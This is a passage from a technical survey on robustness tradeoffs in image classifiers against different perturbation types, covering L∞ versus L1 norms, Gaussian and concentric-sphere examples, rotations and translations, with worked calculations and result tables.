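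Neither attack depends on f, so the bound still holds if a classifier masks its gradients or randomizes its outputs. Combining a classifier robust to L∞ perturbations with one robust to L1 perturbations doesn't help either. If the strong coordinate and the weak ones indicate different labels, an attack has probably taken place, but the combined classifier can't determine which group the attacker reversed.

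The equal class frequencies affect only the 50% figure. If one class made up 70% of the data, the same calculation would limit the average to 70%, which a classifier achieves by always predicting the more common class.

Tramèr and Boneh call two perturbation types mutually exclusive for C classes when every classifier has an average error of at least 1/C. This threshold equals the error of random guessing when there are two classes. With ten equally common classes, the threshold is only 10%, while guessing gives an error of 90%. A threshold of 1 − 1/C would match guessing in both cases.

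Mutual exclusivity is a property of two perturbation sets, including their budgets, on a particular distribution, not of the L∞ and L1 norms in general. Wang and colleagues call it a "fundamental limitation" on joint training, but the theorem doesn't imply mutual exclusivity in their looser sense. A classifier with 30% robust accuracy against each type could improve on both, and the bound would require a trade-off only once the two accuracies added up to 100%.

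### A worked example with 10,000 weak coordinates

With d = 10,000 and α = 2, the budgets are ε∞ = 0.04 and ε1 = 2. Both are small relative to the data. The L∞ budget is 4% of a weak coordinate's standard deviation, and the L1 budget is about 0.025% of a typical input's L1 norm of about 8,000. Neither ball contains the other, because ε1 = 2 lies between ε∞ = 0.04 and d·ε∞ = 400.

Consider a classifier that uses only the sign of the sum of the weak coordinates. The sum has mean 200, and an L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can lower it by at most 2. The mean is then 198, or 1.98 standard deviations above zero, and accuracy falls from 97.7% to 97.6%. An L∞ attacker lowers each of the 10,000 coordinates by 0.04, which lowers the sum by 400. The mean becomes −200, and accuracy falls to 2.3%.

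A classifier that uses only the sign of x₀ has the opposite weakness. An L∞ perturbation of 0.04 never changes that sign, so accuracy stays at p₀. An L1 attacker can reverse the sign by changing x₀ by just over 1, so L1 accuracy is zero.

The most accurate classifier for unperturbed inputs combines both groups, weighting each by the strength of its evidence. For p₀ = 0.95, it adds 73.6 times the sign of x₀ to the sum of the weak coordinates. The table compares this classifier with the other two and with one that ignores its input.

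| Classifier (accuracy, %) | Unperturbed | L∞ noise | L1 noise | Average of L∞ and L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the sum of weak coordinates | 97.7 | 2.3 | 97.6 | 49.9 |
| Sign of the strong coordinate | 95.0 | 95.0 | 0.0 | 47.5 |
| Best combination for unperturbed inputs | 99.2 | 9.8 | 89.5 | 49.7 |
| Same answer for every input | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The averages fall slightly below 50% because an attacker who knows the classifier can do a little better than the attacks in the proof. Against the sum of weak coordinates, for example, reversing x₀ wastes the L1 budget. Against the strong coordinate, the attack in the proof reverses x₀ even on the 5% of inputs where it was already wrong, which makes those answers right, while an attacker who knows the classifier would leave those inputs unchanged.

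With the two single-group classifiers as specialists, the no-tradeoff reference for the average is (95.0 + 97.6)/2 = 96.3%, but the best possible joint model reaches only 50%. Tsipras and colleagues found a milder tradeoff on the same distribution. They prove that a classifier with error at most δ on unperturbed inputs has robust accuracy at most δ·p₀/(1 − p₀) against L∞ noise of size 2η. With p₀ = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on unperturbed inputs can have at most 19% robust accuracy. A classifier that relies on x₀ alone avoids this, with 95% accuracy on both unperturbed and L∞-perturbed inputs. That loses only about four points on unperturbed inputs, but no similar compromise exists when the classifier must handle L1 noise as well as L∞ noise.

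The example also shows how training against one perturbation type can increase vulnerability to another. Tsipras and colleagues analyze a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, for α of at least 4 and p₀ of at most 0.975. They prove that with ordinary training, it has more than 99% accuracy on unperturbed inputs and less than 1% against L∞ noise of size 2η. Adversarial training raises its L∞ accuracy to p₀, for any ε∞ below 1, by making it rely on x₀. In the table, the corresponding change from the best combination to the strong coordinate raises L∞ accuracy from 9.8% to 95.0% and lowers L1 accuracy from 89.5% to zero. The undefended classifier was fairly robust to L1 noise because it used coordinates that an L1 attacker can barely affect, and L∞ training makes it stop using them.

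### Other pairs of norms

The same argument works for many other norms. Reversing x₀ means changing one coordinate by 2, which has size 2 in every norm. Reversing the weak coordinates means changing d of them by 2η each, which has an Lp norm of

2η · d^(1/p) = 2α · d^(1/p − 1/2)

This grows with d for p below 2 and shrinks for p above 2. The table gives the sizes for d = 10,000 and α = 2.

| Norm | Size of change that reverses the strong coordinate | Size of change that reverses all weak coordinates |
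|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 | 400 |
| L4/3 | 2 | 40 |
| L2 | 2 | 4 |
| L4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| L∞ | 2 | 0.04 |

Tramèr and Boneh extend the theorem to any pair of dual norms Lp and Lq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and p is below 2. One such pair is L1 and L∞, and another is L4/3 and L4. The same proof works with budgets of 2 for L4/3 noise and 0.4 for L4 noise. A classifier can still be robust to either type alone, because the strong coordinate keeps its sign under L4 noise and the sum of the weak coordinates keeps 96.4% accuracy under L4/3 noise.

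The proof does not use duality, however. Two perturbation sets are mutually exclusive on this distribution whenever one contains the change that reverses x₀ and the other contains the change that reverses the weak coordinates. For example, L2 and L∞ are not dual to each other, but with α = 10 and d = 10,000 they are mutually exclusive at ε2 = 2 and ε∞ = 0.2. At these sizes, the sum of the weak coordinates has nearly 100% accuracy against L2 noise, and the strong coordinate has accuracy p₀ against L∞ noise.

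*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) had already proved a tradeoff between L2 and L∞ noise on a different distribution. Its result is weaker because it shows only that no decision boundary is optimal for both norms. One boundary could still do well on both.

### The earlier result for linear classifiers

Dual norms matter for linear classifiers. The best linear defence against L∞ noise has a small ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights. This favours sparse classifiers, which put their weight on a few informative coordinates. The best linear defence against L1 noise has a small ‖w‖∞, the largest absolute weight, so it spreads the weight evenly. In the worked example, the classifier that uses only x₀ is as sparse as possible, and the one that sums the weak coordinates gives all 10,000 the same weight.

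*On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) describes this relationship between attacks and weights. It proposes penalising a mixture of ‖w‖₁ and ‖w‖∞ in training, with a parameter that trades some sparsity for more security.

One of the three NeurIPS 2019 reviewers of Tramèr and Boneh's paper pointed out in a published review that researchers already knew about the conflict between L∞ and L1 robustness in linear classifiers, and that the paper showed it for "a toy Gaussian dataset". In a published reply, Tramèr and Boneh wrote that they had missed the earlier work, but that their result holds for every classifier on this distribution, not only linear ones.

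The theorem shows that a more flexible model cannot remove the conflict for this distribution at the stated budgets. A neural network can respond to a coordinate one way when its value is ordinary and another way when it is extreme, which might resolve a conflict that holds only for linear classifiers. Here, x₀ is still 1 or −1 after the L1 attack, so a flexible model has no extreme value to detect.

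### What the theorem depends on

The theorem concerns which classifiers exist, so it holds regardless of capacity, training method or the amount of data. Tsipras and colleagues likewise note that their own tradeoff remains even with unlimited data. A joint model can also fail for other reasons, and theorists have built examples of these too.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes problems for which a classifier with 100% robust accuracy exists, but no training method can find it from the available data. The label is a function of the signs of several large features, and small perturbations cannot change those signs. One additional, tiny feature makes ordinary classification easy, but a robust classifier must ignore it and learn the function. For any dataset size, there is a family of such problems on which every learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust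 accuracy.

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019) instead gives examples where robustness trades off against ordinary accuracy only among simple classifiers, and a more complex classifier avoids the tradeoff. These cases could all look the same in an experiment, because the trained network would fail to be robust in each. More data could help in the first example and a larger network in the second, but neither would help on Tramèr and Boneh's distribution.

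The theorem holds only if each attacker's budget is large enough to reverse an entire group of coordinates, so that no useful information survives both attacks. If ε1 is below 1, the sign of x₀ withstands both L1 and L∞ noise, and a classifier that uses it has accuracy p₀ against each. Tramèr and Boneh also show that a classifier can beat chance on both when ε∞ falls to 1.5η, even with a larger L1 budget of 3.

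Partial protection against the L∞ attacker has a similar effect. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) revisits the tradeoff of Tsipras and colleagues and assumes that an L∞ attacker cannot change some coordinates. The limit on robust accuracy then loosens, even if relatively few coordinates are protected.

The same assumption removes the conflict between L∞ and L1 noise. Suppose that in the worked example the L∞ attacker cannot change 2,500 of the 10,000 weak coordinates. The sum of these 2,500 has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 50, so its sign is right 84.1% of the time, with or without L∞ noise. An L1 attacker can lower the sum by 2, which reduces accuracy to 83.1%. A classifier that uses only these coordinates has an average robust accuracy of 83.6% across the two noise types, even though L∞ noise can still reverse the other three quarters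 of the weak coordinates and L1 noise can still reverse the strong one.

The bound also weakens gradually if the attacks only approximately reverse the two groups. The proof compares class +1 after one attack with class −1 after the other, and does so for both pairings. Let τ be the average, over the two pairings, of the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Repeating the calculation gives

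average robust accuracy ≤ ½ + τ/2

On the distribution of Tramèr and Boneh, τ is 0 and the limit is 50%. The limit would be 75% if τ were 0.5, and the bound would rule nothing out if τ were 1. To apply the argument to real images, a researcher would have to find an L∞ attack on one class and an L1 attack on another that produced nearly the same images. One such pair would be enough, because the limit applies to any pair of attacks within the budgets. Failing to find one wouldn't rule out the limit, because an untested pair might have a smaller τ.

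### How much the result says about real data

Tramèr and Boneh note that their distribution is so simple that it does not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels depend on each other, and information about the label does not divide neatly into one large feature and thousands of tiny independent ones.

On CIFAR-10 at the usual budgets, Croce and Hein's joint model kept more than 45% accuracy against each perturbation type, while guessing among ten classes gives 10%. Unless the attacks missed most of the harmful perturbations, the theorem's full conclusion that L∞ and L1 robustness exclude each other does not hold there. A weaker conflict is still possible, in which some useful features survive both attacks and others survive only one. That would explain why the joint model does much better than chance but worse than models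 trained against only one type.

Another NeurIPS reviewer doubted that the distribution explains what happens in trained networks. The reviewer noted that the tradeoff seemed smaller on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, and that the gradient masking Tramèr and Boneh had found on MNIST didn't appear on CIFAR-10. Some of the results might therefore be artifacts of MNIST, and Tsipras and colleagues' account of adversarial examples might be insufficient.

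Tramèr and Boneh agreed that the gradient masking was specific to MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white. They said the tradeoff on CIFAR-10 was smaller but "still quite noticeable". They tested only two perturbation types at a time on CIFAR-10, because adversarial training of one large network against two types took about two weeks of GPU time, and they didn't know what would happen with four or five. They defended the measurements but didn't address the reviewer's doubt about the explanation. A tradeoff on CIFAR-10 is consistent with the theorem, but limited capacity or poor optimisation could also produce one.

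## Why the best decision boundary changes with the norm

On Tramèr and Boneh's distribution, no classifier does better than chance against both L∞ and L1 perturbations. A milder conflict arises when the boundary furthest from the data in one norm is not the furthest in another. For linear classifiers, Gaussian classes and concentric spheres, we can calculate how much robustness must be lost by using a single boundary.

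### Linear classifiers and dual norms

A linear classifier answers with the sign of w·x + b. Recall from the discussion of robustness curves that, with 1/p + 1/q = 1,

Lp distance to the boundary = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖q

The formula follows from Hölder's inequality, which implies that an attacker with budget ε can change the total w·x + b by at most ε‖w‖q. Some perturbation always reaches this limit. The dual norm ‖w‖q is ‖w‖₁ for L∞ noise, which favors sparse weights, and ‖w‖∞ for L1 noise, which favors weights of similar magnitude.

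Suppose x = (3, 1, 1, 1) belongs to one class and −x to the other. Every linear boundary with b = 0 is equally far from both points. The table gives the distances for three choices of weights.

| Weights | w·x | L∞ distance | L2 distance | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (3, 1, 1, 1) | 12 | 2 | 3.46 | 4 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 6 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |

No boundary can be farther from both points than half the distance between them. This limit is 3 in L∞, 3.46 in L2 and 6 in L1. The sparse weights reach it in L∞, the weights proportional to x in L2, and the even weights in L1.

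A curved boundary would not remove the conflict. The point (−1, 1, 1, 1) is at an L1 distance of 4 from x and an L∞ distance of 2 from −x, and a classifier can give it only one label. So no boundary of any shape can be both more than 4 from x in L1 and more than 2 from −x in L∞. The weights (3, 1, 1, 1) already achieve both distances, but give up a third of the best possible distance in each norm.

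### Dual norms in training

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, prove that training a linear classifier against noise can be the same as penalising the dual norm of its weights. They use the hinge loss of support vector machines, max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)), and let an attacker change the training examples by a total of at most c. If no linear classifier gets every training example right, then for any weights

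worst total loss under attack = total loss without attack + c‖w‖q

The proof depends on the example that the classifier gets wrong. When the attacker moves the total in the harmful direction, the loss on that example rises by the same amount, so using the whole budget on it adds c‖w‖q. The loss on other examples rises no faster, so dividing the budget among examples can't add more.

Training against L∞ noise therefore amounts to penalising ‖w‖₁, and training against L1 noise amounts to penalising ‖w‖∞. In adversarial training each example has its own budget, so the penalty moves inside the loss, which becomes max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖q).

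*On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* applies this result to spam and malware detection. The spam filter used 200 features, each recording whether an email contained a certain word, and the malware detector counted 114 keywords in PDF files. The simulated attackers tried to change few features, as an L1 attacker does. In both tasks, the performance of the support vector machine with the ‖w‖∞ penalty fell most slowly as the attacker changed more features.

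The experiments also tracked how evenly each classifier spread its weights:

E = ‖w‖₁ / (d‖w‖∞)

E ranges from 1/d, when only one weight is nonzero, to 1, when all the weights have the same absolute value. By the distance formula, dE is also the ratio of an input's L1 distance from the boundary to its L∞ distance. The three classifiers in the table have E = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

Classifiers with more even weights were not always more secure. On the PDF files, a classifier trained with a mixture of the ‖w‖₁ and ‖w‖∞ penalties had less even weights than a standard support vector machine but resisted the attack better. The simulated attacker could add keywords but not remove them, because removing them might break the file. A norm treats increases and decreases alike, so it is a poor model of such an attacker.

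### Gaussian classes

Distances from two points don't determine how much accuracy a classifier loses over a whole distribution. Gaussian classes make that calculation possible. Suppose two equally common classes have means μ and −μ, and every coordinate has independent normal noise with variance 1. A linear classifier with b = 0 then has robust accuracy

Φ( (w·μ − ε‖w‖q) / ‖w‖₂ )

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

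Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, prove that the best linear classifier here is also the best classifier of any kind. Their proof considers an attacker who adds −z to every example of the first class and +z to every example of the second. The class means become μ − z and −(μ − z), and no classifier can then be more accurate than Φ(‖μ − z‖₂). The strongest such attack uses the z within the budget that makes μ − z as short as possible. A linear classifier with this μ − z as its weights has a robust accuracy of exactly Φ(‖μ − z‖₂), so neither the attacker nor the classifier can do better.

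The best weights are therefore whatever the strongest attack leaves of the class mean, and this depends on the norm:

- Under L2 noise, the attack shortens μ without turning it, so the best weights stay proportional to μ at every budget.
- Under L∞ noise, the attack moves every coordinate of μ towards zero by ε∞ and erases those smaller than ε∞. This operation is called soft thresholding.
- Under L1 noise, the attack lowers the largest coordinates to a common level until the budget runs out. The best weights are μ with its large coordinates capped.

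In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022) extend the L2 and L∞ rules to classes of unequal frequency, although they prove the L∞ rule best only among linear classifiers. The directions of the weights stay the same, but the boundary shifts towards the rarer class. In one of their examples, each class mean is 1 from the origin and the rarer class makes up 20% of the data. Their formula puts the ordinary boundary 0.69 from the origin, on the rarer class's side. At ε2 = 0.5, the best boundary is 1.39 from the origin, beyond the rarer class's mean.

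### How much accuracy the conflict costs

Consider equally common classes whose mean has one strong coordinate of 2 and 100 weak coordinates of 0.2. Let the budgets be ε∞ = 0.2, ε2 = 1 and ε1 = 1.8. The L∞ attack erases all the weak coordinates, so the best L∞ rule uses only the strong one. The L1 attack lowers the strong coordinate to 0.2, so the best L1 rule weights all 101 coordinates equally. The formula for robust accuracy gives these results:

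| Weights (accuracy, %) | Unperturbed | L∞ noise | L2 noise | L1 noise | Average of L∞ and L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong coordinate only (best for L∞) | 97.7 | 96.4 | 84.1 | 57.9 | 77.2 |
| Proportional to the class mean (best for L2) | 99.8 | 89.8 | 96.6 | 94.0 | 91.9 |
| All coordinates equal (best for L1) | 98.6 | 57.1 | 88.3 | 97.8 | 77.4 |

The rule that uses the class mean keeps about 90% accuracy or more against every type of noise, without any special training for L∞ or L1. Robustness to L∞ noise is therefore compatible with robustness to L1 noise here, even though the L∞ and L1 specialists are each only a little better than chance against the other's noise.

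Some loss is still unavoidable. The best possible average of L∞ and L1 robust accuracy is 92.1%, below the no-tradeoff reference of 97.1%. As in the proof of mutual exclusion, this limit comes from comparing one class after the L∞ attack with the other class after the L1 attack. The first class then has a mean of 1.8 in the strong coordinate and 0 in the others, and the second has a mean of −0.2 in every coordinate. The distance between these means is √(2² + 100 × 0.2²) = 2.83, so no classifier can distinguish the two groups with more than Φ(1.41) = 92.1% accuracy. Swapping the classes gives the same figure, so the limit also applies to average robust accuracy.

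A loss of about five points is therefore unavoidable on this data, but a linear rule comes within 0.2 points of the limit and is useful against both perturbation types.

The conflict disappears if every informative coordinate has the same mean. Soft thresholding or capping equal numbers leaves them equal, so the same direction is best in every norm. Dobriban and colleagues prove this for L2 and L∞ in the simplest case, where only one coordinate carries information.

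### When the attacker's norm does not match the data

L2 perturbations leave the direction of the best rule unchanged only because the noise in the data is equally large in every direction. In general, the noise has a covariance, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Bhagoji and colleagues show that if the attacker's ball has the same shape as the spread of the data, one classifier is best at every budget. If the shapes differ, the best classifier can change with the budget.

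For example, suppose one coordinate has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The second is more reliable because its mean is three standard deviations from zero rather than two. Without an attack, the best rule gives the second coordinate 15 times the weight of the first. But an L2 attacker with a budget of 0.3 can erase the second coordinate's mean, so the best robust rule gives it less than twice the weight of the first. This ratio comes from numerically minimising the signal that remains after the attack, with each coordinate measured in its own standard deviations.

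Different norms usually favour different boundaries because the L1, L2 and L∞ balls have different shapes, and at most one of them can match the spread of a given dataset. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that people impose these norms without regard to the geometry of the data.

### Concentric spheres

The best boundary for balanced Gaussian classes is flat. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell study two classes that need a curved boundary. One class lies on a sphere of radius r₁ in d dimensions, and the other lies on a larger sphere of radius r₂ with the same centre. For each norm, they define the decision axis as the set of points equally far from both classes, and they regard it as the most robust boundary for that norm.

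In L2, the decision axis is the sphere halfway between the two classes. The L∞ axis has a different shape, and they find one of its points as follows:

1. Take the pole of the inner sphere, (0, …, 0, r₁), and place a cube above it so that the middle of the cube's lower face touches the pole. If the cube has half-width Δ, its centre is (0, …, 0, r₁ + Δ).
2. Enlarge the cube, keeping it in contact with the pole, until its upper corners touch the outer sphere. One of these corners is (Δ, …, Δ, r₁ + 2Δ).
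3. The centre is now at an L∞ distance of Δ from both spheres, so it lies on the L∞ axis.

The corner is at a distance r₂ from the origin, which gives

(d − 1)Δ² + (r₁ + 2Δ)² = r₂²

Δ = [ −2r₁ + √(r₁² + 3r₂² + d(r₂² − r₁²)) ] / (d + 3)

With r₁ = 1, r₂ = 1.3 and d = 500, the square root is √351.07 = 18.74, and Δ = 16.74/503 = 0.033. Directly above the pole, the L∞ axis is only 0.033 from the inner sphere, while the L2 axis is 0.15 away. Crossing the L∞ axis therefore takes an L2 attacker at the pole less than a quarter of the budget needed to cross the L2 axis. The gap widens as d grows, because Δ shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

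Khoury and Hadfield-Menell conclude that, in general, no single boundary can be optimally robust in all norms. In their closing section they go further and state that no single model can be robust to attacks under all norms. Their example does not establish either claim. They score a boundary by its distance from the nearest data point, and by this measure the midway sphere is optimal in L∞ as well as in L2. A short calculation for the same radii and dimension shows why:

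1. An attack must have an L2 norm of at least 0.15 to move a point from either class to the midway sphere.
2. A perturbation with L∞ norm ε has an L2 norm of at most ε√d, so an L∞ attack needs a budget of at least 0.15/√500 = 0.0067.
3. Along the diagonal, where all coordinates are equal, the two spheres are only 0.3/√500 = 0.0134 apart in L∞. Any boundary must pass between them there, so it comes within 0.0067 of at least one class.

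Therefore, no boundary can do better in L∞ than the midway sphere, and the L∞ axis only equals it. The same reasoning applies to L1, using the poles instead of the diagonal. An L1 attack needs a budget of at least 0.15 to reach the midway sphere, and the poles of the two spheres are only 0.3 apart. The midway sphere is thus optimal in L1, L2 and L∞.

The two axes differ away from the diagonal, but the gap is large only near the poles, where one coordinate accounts for almost all of a point's length. In 500 dimensions, the length of a random point on a sphere is spread over all its coordinates, so in a typical random direction the L∞ axis has a radius of about 1.145, compared with 1.15 for the midway sphere. The theorem matters when an attacker can start from any point on the spheres, but it implies little loss of accuracy on randomly chosen test points.

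### From decision axes to trained networks

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use their theorem to interpret results on MNIST by Schott and colleagues, who attacked the L∞-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The network's accuracy fell to 35% under L2 attacks and to zero under attacks that limit only the number of changed pixels. Schott and colleagues described this as overfitting to the L∞ norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue instead that the network performed as intended by learning a boundary that is robust in L∞, and that nobody should expect it to be robust in L2. They add that a model proposed by Schott and colleagues shows the opposite pattern, with 80% accuracy under L2 attacks and 8% under L∞ attacks.

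The spheres support only part of this interpretation. A network that learned the L∞ axis would be vulnerable to L2 attacks near the poles. Learning the midway sphere instead would give it the same worst-case L∞ robustness, so L∞ training does not favor the midway sphere. Networks trained against one norm can therefore fail against others even when the data allow a boundary that is optimal for all of them.

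## Pixel noise against rotations and translations

Rotating or shifting an image even slightly moves it outside any norm ball that researchers would normally use, so the distances that explain conflicts between norms help little here. Tramèr and Boneh instead adapt their artificial distribution so that an attacker can move an input's coordinates around. They prove that robustness to these moves and robustness to L∞ noise are nearly mutually exclusive.

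### Moving the strong coordinate

To represent rotations and shifts, Tramèr and Boneh arrange the strong coordinate, x₀, and the d weak ones in a grid, like pixels. The weak coordinates all have the same distribution, so rearranging them makes no statistical difference, and a rotation or shift helps an attacker only by moving x₀. They model a small rotation or shift as a rearrangement that sends x₀ to one of N fixed positions. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give 7 × 7 = 49 positions.

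x₀ also becomes noisy. If it were still exactly 1 or −1, a classifier could recognise it in any position. It now follows a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation 1/α, which is 0.5 when α = 2. The weak coordinates have a mean close to zero and a standard deviation of 1, so many of them also fall near 1 or −1, and a classifier can no longer reliably identify x₀ by its value.

A classifier can resist the moves by ignoring every position that x₀ can reach and adding up the remaining weak coordinates, but L∞ noise then reverses its answer. A classifier that reads x₀ in its usual place resists L∞ noise, but an attacker can move x₀ elsewhere. The theorem states that, with ε∞ = 2η, every classifier has

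average error ≥ 1/2 − O(1/√N)

where η is the mean of a weak coordinate and O(1/√N) stands for a term that shrinks at least as fast as a multiple of 1/√N.

### How the proof works

The L∞ attack is the same as in the theorem about L∞ and L1 noise: it reverses the weak coordinates and leaves x₀ alone. The proof then needs a move that makes the strong coordinate look as if it came from the other class while hardly disturbing the weak ones. Tramèr and Boneh build one as follows:

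1. The attacker swaps x₀ with the coordinate at a random one of the N positions.
2. The result is nearly indistinguishable from an input whose coordinates are all weak. The ratio of the two probability densities is an average of N terms, one for each place where x₀ might be. Each term averages 1 for an all-weak input, so the ratio typically differs from 1 by only about 1/√N.
3. The same would be true if the hidden coordinate had come from the opposite class. An input that hides a strong coordinate from class +1 therefore looks almost the same as one that hides a strong coordinate from class −1.
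4. The attacker now acts as if a strong coordinate from the opposite class were hidden in the input. It calculates how likely each position is to contain it, picks a position with those probabilities and moves the value there into the usual place of x₀.

Step 4 usually puts in place a weak coordinate whose value happens to be close to the one the attacker needs. For label +1, d = 200 and α = 2, about ten of the 48 weak coordinates within reach lie within 0.5 of −1. The two moves together still send x₀ to one of the N positions, so the attacker stays within its budget.

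Inputs from class +1 after this attack look almost like inputs from class −1 after the L∞ attack, and vice versa. A classifier that gets one group right must therefore get most of the other wrong. In the earlier bound on average robust accuracy, ½ + τ/2, the distance τ is now of order 1/√N, whereas it was exactly zero for L∞ and L1 noise.

### The case of 49 positions

For d ≥ 200, α = 2 and N = 49, Tramèr and Boneh show that each attack is easy to resist on its own. Predicting from the sign of x₀ is at least 92% accurate against L∞ noise, and the classifier that ignores the 49 positions is at least 95% accurate against the moves, so the two average at least 93.5%. They then estimate the distance between the attacked distributions from 100,000 samples and find that no single classifier can average more than about 57.5% accuracy across both attacks.

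This limit corresponds to a τ of about 0.15. Because τ shrinks as 1/√N, four times as many positions would lower the limit to roughly 54%. An attacker restricted to shifts of one pixel has only nine positions, which would raise the limit to about two thirds. The conflict is severe only when the attacker can move x₀ to many positions.

The proof also requires that rotating or translating a picture leave no trace. The usual attack on photographs does leave one, because it fills the gaps at the edges with black pixels. Tramèr and Boneh point out that a CIFAR-10 classifier could send pictures with these black areas to a rotation-translation specialist and all others to an L∞ specialist. This classifier would match the no-tradeoff reference for average accuracy, though not necessarily for union accuracy, so this version of the attack does not force a tradeoff in average accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their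 jointly trained network didn't learn to separate the pictures this way, which they think may reflect a limitation of adversarial training. Engstrom and colleagues also consider filling the gaps with a reflection of the picture, which would remove this clue.

### A theorem about random rotations

*Can we have it all?* (Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, 2021) studies random rotations instead of ones an attacker selects. In its version of the distribution, x₀ again equals y with probability p and −y otherwise, and it stays fixed, like the pixel at the centre of a rotation. The weak coordinates shift cyclically around it by a random number of steps, which can represent, for example, a random quarter turn.

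Shifting identical weak coordinates would have no effect, so Kamath and colleagues give them a pattern of signs. The mean of weak coordinate t is 2cₜy/√d, where cₜ is 1 or −1. They take the pattern from an error-correcting code, so any shifted copy differs from the original in at least 3/8 of the positions. The best classifier for unshifted inputs is at least 97% accurate on them, but at most 85% accurate on shifted ones. The 85% limit comes from the published proof, which undercounts the noise in the sum; the true limit is about 69%. Random rotations therefore lower this classifier's accuracy even when no attacker chooses them.

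The L∞ budget is 4/√d, twice the size of a weak coordinate's mean. That is enough for L∞ noise to imitate any shift and reverse the label's effect on the weak coordinates at the same time. Writing A∞ for accuracy under L∞ noise and Aₛ for accuracy under random shifts, Kamath and colleagues prove

A∞ ≤ 1 − Aₛ(1 − p)/p

Both accuracies can be high when x₀ is reliable, although they conclude otherwise. With p = 0.95, the sign of x₀ achieves 95% accuracy under both shifts and L∞ noise, since neither perturbation can change it. Their bound would allow even a classifier with perfect accuracy under shifts to have 94.7% under L∞ noise. The inequality of Tsipras and colleagues, which also holds for the shifted inputs, is stricter and allows a classifier with 99% accuracy under shifts at most 19% under L∞ noise. The conflict only concerns accuracy above p, whereas Tramèr and Boneh's theorem limits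 every classifier to little better than chance.

The supplement to *Can we have it all?* goes further and argues that high L∞ robustness can reduce accuracy under random shifts to the level of guessing. The argument lets p approach 1/2 while the L∞ error approaches zero, but these can't both happen, because no classifier for this distribution can have an L∞ accuracy above p.

### Rotation training and noise training on real images

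The experiments of Kamath and colleagues are stronger evidence than their theorem. The experiments cover MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. For each standard convolutional network, including VGG16 and ResNet18, the researchers also trained a rotation-equivariant version. A layer is equivariant to rotation if turning its input turns its output in a corresponding way. The equivariant networks achieve this for quarter turns by applying every filter in four orientations.

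They trained equivariant and standard networks on pictures with random rotations, widening the range in steps from 0 to 180 degrees either way, and separately on random shifts of up to half the picture's width. As the range grew, both kinds of network became more stable under rotations and shifts but less stable under L∞ noise, and the average distance from test images to the decision boundary shrank. However, none of these networks had been trained against L∞ noise, so they had little robustness to lose, and the decline on CIFAR-10 appears at noise budgets of around 2/255 or less.

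Kamath and colleagues tested the other direction by training networks against L∞ noise, with budgets of up to 0.4 on MNIST and 8/255 on the two CIFAR datasets. Larger budgets made the networks' predictions less stable under random rotations and shifts. The effect was similar with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that explicitly balances robustness against ordinary accuracy.

The table gives their results for VGG16 on CIFAR-10. The L∞ budget is 8/255, and the rotations are by random angles of up to 180 degrees in either direction.

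| Training (accuracy, %) | Unperturbed | L∞ noise | Random rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9 | 0.1 | 34.0 |
| Random rotations | 85.0 | 0.0 | 83.8 |
| L∞ noise | 80.1 | 44.9 | 33.1 |
| L∞ noise, then random rotations | 85.5 | 0.0 | 84.0 |
| Random rotations, then L∞ noise | 81.0 | 45.8 | 33.2 |
| L∞ noise on rotated images | 54.6 | 32.8 | 53.7 |
| Random rotations, then curriculum | 66.6 | 37.2 | 63.0 |

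Here L∞ training barely affects accuracy under rotation, which falls by only 0.9 points even though unperturbed accuracy falls by almost 13. The tradeoff is clear when one network must learn both kinds of robustness. A network trained on one and then the other keeps only the robustness it learned last. A network trained on both at once averages 43.2% across L∞ noise and rotations, compared with a no-tradeoff reference of 64.3%. Some of that gap may arise because its training task is harder. This network must resist noise on images at every angle, while the test applies noise only to upright ones.

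Kamath and colleagues propose a curriculum as a partial remedy. It starts with small perturbations and enlarges them each time the learning rate drops, for example from 120 to 150 to 180 degrees and from 2/255 to 4/255 to 8/255. Applied after a first stage of rotation training, the curriculum raises the average to 50.1%, which closes about a third of the gap. The architecture and dataset are the same, so at least that part of the gap came from the training procedure. Growing the noise budget gradually matters more for accuracy under rotation than growing the range of angles gradually. That accuracy still reached 61.1% with the full range of angles from the start, but only 55.5% with the full noise budget from the start.

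The L∞ scores look fairly reliable. Raising the number of attack steps from 10 to 100 lowered them by less than two points, although the paper reports no gradient-free attack. The rotation test is much more lenient because it uses random angles. Engstrom and colleagues found that training on random rotations and shifts helped only marginally on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who searches for the worst one. For a stronger defence, they drew ten random transformations of each picture and trained on the one with the highest loss.

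*Robust Perception through Equivariance* (2023) accepts the finding that training for equivariance can reduce robustness to noise, and avoids this by leaving the training unchanged. Its method instead adjusts each attacked image at classification time so that the network's features respond more consistently to transformations.

### Choosing a balance between the two

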